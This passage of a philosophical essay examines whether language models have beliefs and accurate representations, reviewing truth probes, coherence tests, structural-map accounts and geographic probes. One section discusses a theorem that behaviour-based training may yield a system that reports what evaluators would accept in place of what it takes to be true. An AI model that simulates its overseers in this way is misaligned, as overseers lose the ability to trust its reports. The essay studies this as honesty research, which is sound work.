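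But the argument also draws a conclusion about everything inside the model, and Herrmann and Levinstein think this is a mistake. A system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Humans evolved to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave more offspring. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. In the story about Anna, for example, a model that confused her belief with the real colour would predict some of the answers badly. Chalmers adds that the later phase of training often rewards true answers directly.

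This reply shows only that a model trained on prediction could track the truth. The model could also predict well using shallower patterns, so we need evidence about what it does. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests a precise version of the question by giving ordinary language models long sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer can't see the hidden state but can assign a probability to each possible one, and these probabilities together are called the belief state. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones, so an observer who tracked only the next token's probabilities would lose information.

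Linear probes could decode the belief state from the models' activations. The researchers compared the probes' success with how well they could recover the belief state from next-token probabilities alone. As expected, the probes found nothing extra for a process called Mess3, where the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. This is a good check that the method doesn't find a difference where there is none.

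The study counts against the idea that a model's activations can encode only the odds of the next token. A critic could still reply, with some force, that the hidden process is just a source of tokens, unlike a city or a cup. But the people who wrote the training texts were often describing cities and cups, so a model that represents the source of a text well may have to represent some of what the text is about.

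### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers calls the attempt to find a system's attitudes towards propositions "propositional interpretability". Its long-term aim is to produce a thought log, a running list of the most important things a system believes, wants or considers likely. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

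We could not tell what a system represents from a list of its active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would not know whether the system believes it, since it might only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers admits that current methods mostly find concepts. One popular method uses a sparse auto-encoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. A little under half seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. One responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about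 the bridge. But the unit doesn't represent any claim about the bridge, such as that it is in San Francisco, so it can't be true or false.

Probes can find states that more closely resemble propositions. In a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, a network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations whether a given square held a black disc, a white disc or none. When they altered the activations so that a probe classified a black disc as white, the network's predictions better matched the legal moves for a board with a white disc there.

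In the unfinished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov objects that this doesn't show that the network encodes propositions. The network might encode locations and colours separately, and the probe might combine them. The activations would then contain enough information to work out whether "there is a black disc on e4" is true, without containing the proposition.

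How serious this objection is depends on what a proposition has to be. If it must be a structure made of concepts, the objection is a good one, and a probe's success doesn't answer it. But a map can be true or false without having a sentence's structure, and Chalmers counts map-like states as attitudes in a generalised sense. The network still needs some way to keep track of which colour goes with which square. If it encoded only that there are black discs and that some squares are occupied, it couldn't be right or wrong about e4 in particular. The altered moves are some evidence that it does keep track. For language models, Chalmers cites a 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that first finds the names and countries in a model's activations and then tests which are bound together. It can thus decode that Greg, rather than someone else, lives in Italy.

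Tsvetkov also worries that possible interpretations would multiply so much that this way of explaining a network would be less useful than its rivals. One source of extra propositions is easy to deal with. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active or most significant attitudes.

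Choosing between interpretations that pick out different facts is harder. In Othello, the disc on e4 might be black and also belong to the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports how accurately linear probes read each description. A probe for black, white and empty squares was right 74% of the time, worse than the 80% Garg could get by knowing only who had placed each disc and ignoring later captures. A probe for "mine", "theirs" and empty was right 99% of the time. So it seems better to interpret this network as representing whose disc it is than what colour it is. The evidence won't always be so one-sided, but rival interpretations can lead to different predictions about how easily a probe will read them.

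### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for something more specific than Chalmers does. They define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to decide what to output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs work badly on models. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them pick one and paying them a dollar if it is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it.

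They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires that what we decode from the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness partly because it is easier to test. They don't demand accuracy about everything. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts with what the speaker says about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy, and allows that the speaker may be wrong about a great deal.

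The decoded beliefs or credences must be at least roughly coherent, though not perfectly so, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. This coherence must still hold when a sentence is rephrased. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The method must also work for combinations of sentences. If it can decode beliefs about Paris and about Proust, it must be able to decode a belief in a sentence that joins the two with "and". Otherwise, we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be.

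Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A model that marks truth along one direction in its activations, but reverses that direction for sentences about plants, would do badly on this standard even if it never made an error about plants. Uniformity matters because we want to decode what a model represents as true on questions whose answers we don't know, so we need a method that carries over from ones we can check. Models could range from having a single direction that marks truth for all sentences to having no consistent direction even for a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between.

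The uniformity standard seems to concern the interpreter more than the model. If someone later discovered a rule for which direction to use on which subject, the model would count as more uniform even though nothing in it had changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this. They also accept that a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

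Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, as a believer relies on beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this in 2023. They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, replaced the part of the activations that seemed to encode truth with the part for falsity, and checked whether the models then gave the right answer a lower probability, much as in Harding's test for use. Outside such simple tasks it is hard to know what output to expect, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. For example, true beliefs help both a liar and an honest witness, but the two will say different things.

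### Why early truth probes failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true from false statements using a model's activations, with accuracy as the only standard. The probes did well on the statements they had collected, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of these statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Random guessing would get about 50%. The probes did badly even when they were also trained on other negated sentences.

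A different method, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It searches for a probe whose values for a sentence and for its negation add up to about 1:

$$p(s) + p(\text{not-}s) \approx 1$$

The method also favours values near 0 or 1, to rule out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, perhaps because properties other than truth can nearly satisfy the formula. For example, let $p(s)$ be 1 if most people in the West believe $s$ and 0 if they don't. For most simple facts, if people believe a sentence, they don't believe its negation, so this $p$ satisfies the formula nearly as well as truth does.

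A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that it detects truth. To train or test a probe, researchers need sentences they can label with confidence, so they choose settled facts and avoid disputed claims about free will or economics. But settled facts are also widely believed, accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe that detects one of these properties will therefore score almost as well as one that detects truth. The two probes would give different results on disputed claims, but researchers can't label those claims confidently enough to use them as a test.

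Researchers can distinguish truth from some related properties, such as being widely believed, by adding sentences on which the two differ. For example, many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, so a probe for what people believe should classify that false sentence as true. But apart from slips, people label as true exactly what they accept as true, so no dataset they label themselves can separate "true" from "accepted by the people who made this dataset". A high score on such a dataset is equally good evidence that the probe detects either property.

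### Negation, wording and difficulty

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied the problem with negation by training a probe at each layer of four models. They trained the probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that guesses.

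In the main example, a model with 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on the affirmative sentences from layer 4 on. On the negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. Their errors were systematic, because they almost always ranked the false sentences above the true ones. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and the country belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

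In the middle layers, the probes began to work on negated sentences too. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that marks truth regardless of negation with one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for roughly 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. So the network seems to compute first whether the parts of the sentence match and only later whether the sentence is true. This may explain some of the earlier failures, though perhaps not all, since some of those probes were trained on negated sentences.

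The study found weaker evidence that models represent truth in the same way across different kinds of statements. For simple arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements about how many cities on a list are in Germany, probes could separate true from false only in later layers. Probes trained on simple facts also carried over much less well to statements that take several steps to check. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction that the probes found and could improve how well they carried over to other factual statements. Perhaps a model doesn't routinely mark every sentence it reads as true or false, and the instruction partly creates the state that the probe detects.

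A probe might also do well just by picking up on the wording. To test this, Garg computed a floor for Marks and Tegmark's probes, which is the accuracy a classifier can get from short sequences of letters and words in the statements, without using the language model. Within most sets of statements, the floor was near chance. For sets that compare two numbers, it was 97% to 99%, so we can learn little about the model from a high probe score on those sets.

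The best evidence comes from training on one kind of statement and testing on another. After training on the number comparisons, the wording classifier got 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. Garg expresses the result as the share of the possible improvement over the floor that a probe achieves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

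The wording classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% to 99% when trained on statements about cities, including negated ones, and tested on negated statements about translations. How numbers are written can't help anyone judge a translation, so these probes must be detecting something more general. They could be detecting what people accept rather than what is true, since people also accept the correct translations.

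### Tests of the four standards

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four standards together. It applied linear probes to the activations passed between layers and to single attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, but their coherence was only moderate. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence for the use standard. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence for uniformity, and the results for single heads were especially encouraging.

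Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single kind of statement, which may explain why their work seems to conflict with the finding on uniformity. There could be a common direction that a probe needs varied examples to find, because other directions work just as well when it learns from only one kind of sentence. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalism defines a belief by what it does, so evidence that a model uses a state matters a lot on that view, though it would matter less to someone who thinks belief requires consciousness.

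Coherence is the weakest of their four results. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured it in more detail in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They studied 12 models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probes gave each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. The "neither" category covered statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

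In the logic used for this test, a conditional of the form "Given that *Q*, *P*" is true only if *P* is true, so its probability of being true can't be higher than that of *P*. For example, if a probe gives 0.90 to "Surat is in India" and 0.92 to "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Surat is in India", the two values are incoherent. This is one of four constraints, and a slight error can break any of them. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met all four exactly.

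They then calculated how far each set of probabilities was from the nearest coherent one. The median distance across models was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions. A distance of 0.05 means that each probability would typically have to change by five percentage points for the set to become coherent. The probabilities were almost never coherent but were usually fairly close, and they were closest where the facts were most clear-cut.

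Some of this coherence may come from the probes rather than the models. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels that followed the same logic and calibrated its output, so it would tend to produce fairly coherent numbers if it could tell true statements from false ones at all. They treat the probabilities as estimates from the activations, not as direct observations of a model's credences.

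They did find some connection with behaviour. They called a belief more stable if its probability stayed above a threshold given more of the other statements the model didn't reject. Then they paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs, but only 11 of the 36 differences had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. This is modest evidence that the relations among the decoded probabilities matter to what a model does.

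### Whether training can make a model report its beliefs

If a model does have beliefs, developers might try to avoid probes altogether by training it to report them honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the question is about the value of $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when

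$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to its own model of the world. An answer can be honest but false if the system is mistaken, or dishonest but true by accident.

Suppose engineers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. They reward it when its answer matches their own verdict, and their verdicts are right throughout training. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineers would say. Both policies receive the same reward in training, but they later give different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice.

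The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, and that the training method does not favour any of the systems that do equally well in training. Then, instead of an honest system, the method may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective in all conditions simulates the evaluator.

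The main theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. A method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, perhaps because honesty was simpler to learn, would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. They also assume that the system has a model of the world with definite probabilities, so the proof can't help to show that language models have beliefs.

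The theorem covers only training that depends solely on behaviour. It doesn't cover methods that use activations, such as truth probes, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback from interpretability methods might help. But a truth probe is also trained on labels that people supply, and on those labels "true" and "what these people would accept" coincide, just as the two policies for judging code coincide in training. A probe might well find the model's mark for truth if that is the easiest thing to find, but we can't tell from its score on the labelled sentences whether it has.

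## Accuracy as a match of structure between network and world

A truth probe looks for sentences that a model marks as true, but much of what a network can do may not be reducible to a list of sentences. In *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?* (2009), Paul Churchland therefore replaces truth with "representational success", a standard that doesn't require sentences and is roughly the kind of success a good map has.

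The proposal starts from a network's middle, or hidden, layer. If this layer has 60 units, each input produces 60 activations, which specify a point in a 60-dimensional space. Training moves these points. Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, describes one of Churchland's favourite examples, a network that learned to reproduce pictures of faces at its output. After training, male and female faces lay in separate regions of the hidden layer's space, and pictures of the same person lay together. A network can find such groups without labels if it has to compress each picture to fit a smaller hidden layer.

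Churchland treats a space like this as a map. *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, 2011) explains that a street map succeeds because distances on the paper preserve distances in the town. A hidden layer succeeds to the extent that distances between its points preserve similarities among things in the world.

### A score for maps

Suppose we give a network $N$ things, such as photographs of faces. Let $h_i$ be the list of activations that thing $i$ produces, and let $D_{ij}$ be how much things $i$ and $j$ really differ. A natural way to put Churchland's idea into a formula is

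$$S = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert,\; D_{ij}\big)$$

This is the correlation, over all pairs of things, between their distance in the network and their difference in the world. It is 1 if the two sets of distances match perfectly apart from their scale, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers make comparisons of this sort under the name "representational similarity analysis". It is one of the tools that have revealed matches between language models and the world, according to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

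For example, suppose three towns are 30, 40 and 50 km apart. On a good map they are 3, 4 and 5 cm apart, and $S$ is 1. If the printer swaps the names of the two closest towns, the map's distances for the same pairs become 3, 5 and 4 cm, and $S$ falls to 0.5.

Some mistakes leave the score unchanged. A mirror image of a street map preserves every distance, so $S$ is still 1, but a driver who follows it will turn left instead of right. Or suppose the driving network encodes 12 metres for an obstacle at 10 metres, 24 for one at 20 and 36 for one at 30. Every distance is a fifth too long, but $S$ is still 1, so the two-metre error from the driving case doesn't lower the score. This seems right if the later layers have adapted to the stretched scale, but wrong if they respond to the obstacle at 10 metres by braking as they should for one at 12.

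### The map and the place on it

We can't calculate $S$ for a single activation pattern, because one point has no distances. Two points have only one distance between them, and a correlation needs more than one. Guarini and colleagues conclude that representational success belongs to many representations at once, not to any single activation pattern.

According to Isaac, Churchland thinks that we understand the present state of the world by locating ourselves on a map we already have, which he calls "indexing" the map. A momentary activation marks our location, like the "you are here" sticker on a map. The map depends on the weights, since they determine where every possible input would land. Churchland regards the information in the weights as the network's theory, and he counts two sets of weights as the same theory if they produce the same distances between points.

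A network can therefore have a good map and still put a particular input in the wrong place on it. Suppose a network's hidden layer arranges faces very well, but in bad light a photograph of Anna lands among the photographs of Maria. If we calculated $S$ from hundreds of clear photographs, it doesn't reflect this mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to say where the photograph should have landed, given who is in it. That is very close to asking whether the state is veridical in Burge's sense, which applies to one state at a time. So even if Churchland is right about maps, his standard doesn't replace the older one for particular occasions.

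### Two networks that sort faces

Guarini and colleagues trained small networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Each photograph had 64 × 91 pixels, so each network had 5,824 inputs, followed by 60 hidden units and one output unit. An output above 0.5 counted as "male" and one below 0.5 as "female". They split the 89 usable photographs into sets of 44 and 45, trained one network on the first set and tested it on the second, then did the reverse with another network. Each network started from random weights and correctly classified about 89% of the faces it had not seen.

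The researchers paired every face with its nearest neighbour in each hidden layer, averaged each pair, paired the averages, and so on. This produced a tree showing how the layer grouped the faces. The two networks' trees overlapped but differed in important ways, perhaps partly because the networks had learned from different photographs. However, two networks trained on all 89 photographs from different random starting weights could also end up with different trees, although both classified every photograph correctly. The researchers don't quantify the differences, and a few small changes in distance can rearrange a tree like this, so it is hard to say how differently the layers were organised.

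Guarini and colleagues first conclude that two conflicting maps of the same faces may be equally successful. Two inconsistent theories can't both be true, so representational success is not the same as truth. They think Churchland might be happy to accept this.

He could also reply that the maps aren't rivals. One network may group faces mainly by their jaws and the other by their eyebrows, much as a road map and a geological map of the same county group places differently without contradicting each other. But then we have to say which similarities in the world a map preserves, not just that it preserves some, and nothing in the task of sorting faces seems to settle this.

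They also conclude that we can judge a network's performance without knowing its map. If two-year-old Jasmine can tell boys from girls by their faces, we can rely on her to do so even if we know nothing about how her brain arranges faces. This is a problem for Churchland because, in his theory of knowledge, he defines a network's reliability in terms of representational success.

Guarini and colleagues accept that preserved distances can explain why something is reliable. If a road map puts your exit 10 km ahead when it is 100 metres ahead, you will probably miss it. But if many different sets of similarities would work equally well for sorting faces, we can say only that the network has preserved one of them.

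I think—

so a defender of Churchland might begin—that a good map shows its worth only when the task changes. Two people may reach the station equally quickly by their usual route, but if the road is closed, the one who knows the layout of the town will do better. This is a fair point, and it suggests keeping structural accuracy as a separate standard instead of using it to define good performance.

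### Which distance to measure

To calculate $S$, we need a measure of distance between two activation patterns, and Guarini and colleagues point out that there are many. Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line between the patterns, city-block distance adds up the differences for each unit, and Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the activations vary. A street map clearly has one relevant kind of distance, but it isn't obvious that a hidden layer that sorts faces does.

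A layer with two units shows how much this matters. Suppose three inputs produce the activations

$$A = (0,0), \qquad B = (3,0), \qquad C = (0,2)$$

C is 2 away from A, and B is 3 away, so C is nearer. Now double the second unit's activation for every input, and halve the weights on its outgoing connections. C moves to (0,4), and B becomes A's nearest neighbour. But the next layer multiplies each activation $a$ by a weight $w$, and

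$$\frac{w}{2} \times 2a = wa$$

so it receives exactly what it received before. The network's output is the same for every possible input. If the real differences among the three things equalled the original distances, $S$ was 1 before the change and is about 0.37 after it.

We can double the unit's activation by doubling all its incoming weights, along with any constant it adds to its sum. This is exact if the unit's function $g$ satisfies

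$$g(cz) = c\,g(z) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

Units that replace negative sums with zero satisfy this condition, as do units that pass on their sum unchanged. Units with an S-shaped function, such as the sigmoid, do not. Doubling the sigmoid's input from 1 to 2 does not double its output, which rises only from about 0.73 to about 0.88. Guarini and colleagues report results for sigmoid units, so this rescaling would not be exact in their networks, but they would still have to choose a measure of distance.

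Dividing each unit's activations by their typical spread cancels the doubling, but then a unit that barely affects the later layers counts as much as one that affects them strongly. It seems better to weight each unit by its outgoing connections. If the second unit's outgoing weight was 1, C's weighted distance from A is 2 × 1 = 2 before the change and 4 × ½ = 2 after it.

However, the face networks have only one output unit, so weighting by the outgoing connections reduces 60 dimensions to a single sum, and the map shrinks to a line from "female" to "male". Most of the differences between the two family trees would disappear, along with most of the structure that made the hidden layer look like a map.

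### Hexagons and houses

Isaac objects that a match of structure is not enough for representation, because some hexagons represent France and others do not. France is roughly hexagonal, so a hexagonal bathroom tile matches its outline about as well as a hexagon a teacher draws in a geography lesson, but only the teacher's hexagon represents France.

Isaac also doubts that Churchland can compare spaces of different dimensions. Churchland's method is like laying one flat map over another and rotating it until they fit. Different brains usually have different numbers of neurons for the same job, and it isn't obvious how to lay a space with 60 dimensions over one with 80. The score $S$ avoids this difficulty, because a distance is a single number in either space. But we would have to show both systems the same things and would still need a suitable measure of distance for each.

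The review of the same book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different objection, that some lasting knowledge is neither a momentary activation nor part of the enduring structure of the world that Churchland's maps are supposed to capture. Suppose a colleague points out her house to you. You will still know next week where she lives, and the reviewer thinks this requires a lasting link between a region of your map of faces and a region of your map of places. Remembering that three red tomatoes smashed on the kitchen floor would similarly link regions for colour, number, vegetables and location.

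The review calls such a structure a sentence in the language of thought, a system of mental representations that combine reusable parts. The case for parts that combine is convincing, but the parts may not have to combine as words do in a sentence. For example, writing a colleague's name beside a house on a map also links a person to a place, though maps lack much of the structure of sentences.

$S$ is also a poor measure of whether a single fact is right. If a map has 1,000 places and one is in the wrong spot, this affects 999 of the 499,500 distances, or 0.2%. The score would hardly change, even if that place was the only one you needed to find.

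### Structure that the system uses

The usual reply to the hexagon problem is that a match of structure counts only if the system uses it. Williams explains that philosophers who base representation on structure rarely think a match is enough, because matches are easy to find. For example, if neurons differed slightly in colour, we could pair them with objects so that the differences in colour matched some relation among the objects. The colours still wouldn't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

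Williams divides use into two requirements. Causal sensitivity means later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. Success relevance means the system does better at its task because those relations match something outside it. Suppose distances among activation patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its activation patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog.

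The best-known case that seems to meet both requirements is in rats. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus becomes active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the brain searches this network while the rat is still, following the connections between cells to find a short path. If these models are right, a rat whose cells matched its surroundings badly would choose bad routes.

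Language models are harder to assess because they deal only with text. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between models' activations for colour words and how people perceive colours. The models may instead be using a match with the statistics of colour words. If people write about turquoise and blue in similar contexts, the words' statistics will reflect the similarities between the colours, and the match with the colours could be a side effect.

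There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answers questions about capital cities partly by adding a list of numbers to its activations, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same list while the model was processing another country, the output often moved towards that country's capital, as from "China" to "Beijing". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that models may use the offset between a country and its capital as a relation.

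Success relevance depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict text. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on prediction supports describing the task as predicting text, whereas later training on people's ratings supports a different description.

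### What a "world model" requires

Machine-learning researchers often ask whether a network has a "world model", and some have recently tried to define the term. Williams cites Yildirim and Paul, who require a world model to represent real things, relations and processes in a way that preserves structure and affects behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a more detailed definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. The world is the living room, and the world model is a simplified version of it, consisting of the robot's position on a floor plan.

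Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the camera image of it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the image into activations. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the correct position on the floor plan. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$, such as a weighted sum, for which

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) \approx \varphi(w)$$

So far, this only requires that a probe works. Li and colleagues therefore add three conditions to rule out trivial cases:

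- The model is learned if no equally simple function could read the same thing directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read it from the output, because then the task itself would have forced the network to represent it.
- It is causal if it helps to determine some aspect of the output.

Their example of a causal model is a single unit in a network that predicted the text of Amazon reviews. The unit's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Researchers could make the network write negative or positive reviews by fixing the activation at different values.

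A program can perform well without meeting this definition. It could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up moves in a table, and Li and colleagues don't think it's useful to say this program has a model of the game. This fits the second conclusion from the face networks, that performance and maps are different things to evaluate.

The definition also makes the choice of distance less important. If we double a unit's activations, halving that unit's weight in a weighted sum produces the same reading. However, the probe now determines which directions in activation space to read and how far to stretch each one, so some of the map may come from the probe rather than the network.

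### Maps of places in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in language models from the Llama-2 family. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes on the activations at each name's last token to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. On places not used to train the probes, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. More flexible probes did only slightly better.

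Even so, $S$ might not be high for the whole activation space. Gurnee and Tegmark found that several of the directions along which the activations varied most separated different types of thing, such as cities and natural landmarks. Two places could therefore be far apart in activation space because one is a city and the other a lake. If there is a map, it lies along only some directions.

Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has one direction for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on, but no information about where those countries are. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training examples and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's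 error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something about geography beyond the countries' names.

Later checks measured how well a probe could predict a place's location from its name alone. Garg's wording test, using only the letters in each name, gave an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world, 0.46 for places in the United States and 0.33 for places in New York City. For the world and the United States, the published probes achieved 63% to 77% of the possible improvement over these scores. For New York, they scored 0.22 with the smallest model and 0.36 with the largest, so they give no clear evidence of a map of the city. Names there often include a borough or a number, which helps to locate the place.

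Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors as a stronger comparison. Each word's vector is a fixed list of numbers that records which other words it tends to appear with, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz also used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which give each place its own vector even if it shares its name with another. The table gives the results for 5,984 held-out places. The last column is the correlation between predicted and actual coordinates within countries. Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude.

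| What the probe reads | $R^2$ | Median error | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static vector for the place's article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The static vectors for articles match Pythia on $R^2$, as Barenholtz emphasises, but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs, so the two maps aren't equally good. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can hide a big difference in typical error.

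Knowing only which country a place is in is also enough to get a high $R^2$ for world coordinates. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country would yield 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any of the models. Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country, but its activations also contain some information about where places are within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe on the remainder ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53.

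The harder test left out a whole continent. Predictions from every set of vectors and activations were then worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2 was about 150 degrees, out of a possible 180. This is strong evidence against a single world map that a linear probe can read everywhere, but weaker evidence against a map of some other shape, because a linear probe treats longitude as a straight line rather than a circle.

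The word vectors suggest that the geography comes from patterns in which words appear together. In Barenholtz's data, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If a continuous quantity such as location influences which words appear together, a linear probe can recover it from vectors that summarise those co-occurrence statistics.

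Li and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote that more work was needed to show that the map in Gurnee and Tegmark's models is learned. A map in the activations would be unsurprising if the input already contained word statistics. But these models receive only a name as input, and the statistics come from training and are stored in the weights. The models therefore add information to the name, even if they add little to what was in the training text.

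A map's origin doesn't make it inaccurate either. A cartographer who works only from travellers' letters can still draw a good map of a coast. The map's origin in word statistics matters more to whether the model uses it as a map of places or only to predict words. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units that respond to a place's location, whether the place is a city or a landmark, and they take this as very strong evidence that the model uses location. It is good evidence that the probe didn't invent the map, since these units were trained only to predict text. But they also say that they have barely begun to study how the model uses the map. To show that it guides the model's answers, we would have to shift the model's representation of a city along the probe's directions and check whether the model then names different neighbours for that city.

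## What a representation has to be accurate about, and whether success shows that it is

A street map of Lyon may match Lyon perfectly and still mislead a visitor who uses it in Marseille. So a representation is accurate only if it matches what it is supposed to represent on that occasion, which the philosopher Robert Cummins calls its target.

### What a state matches and what it is for

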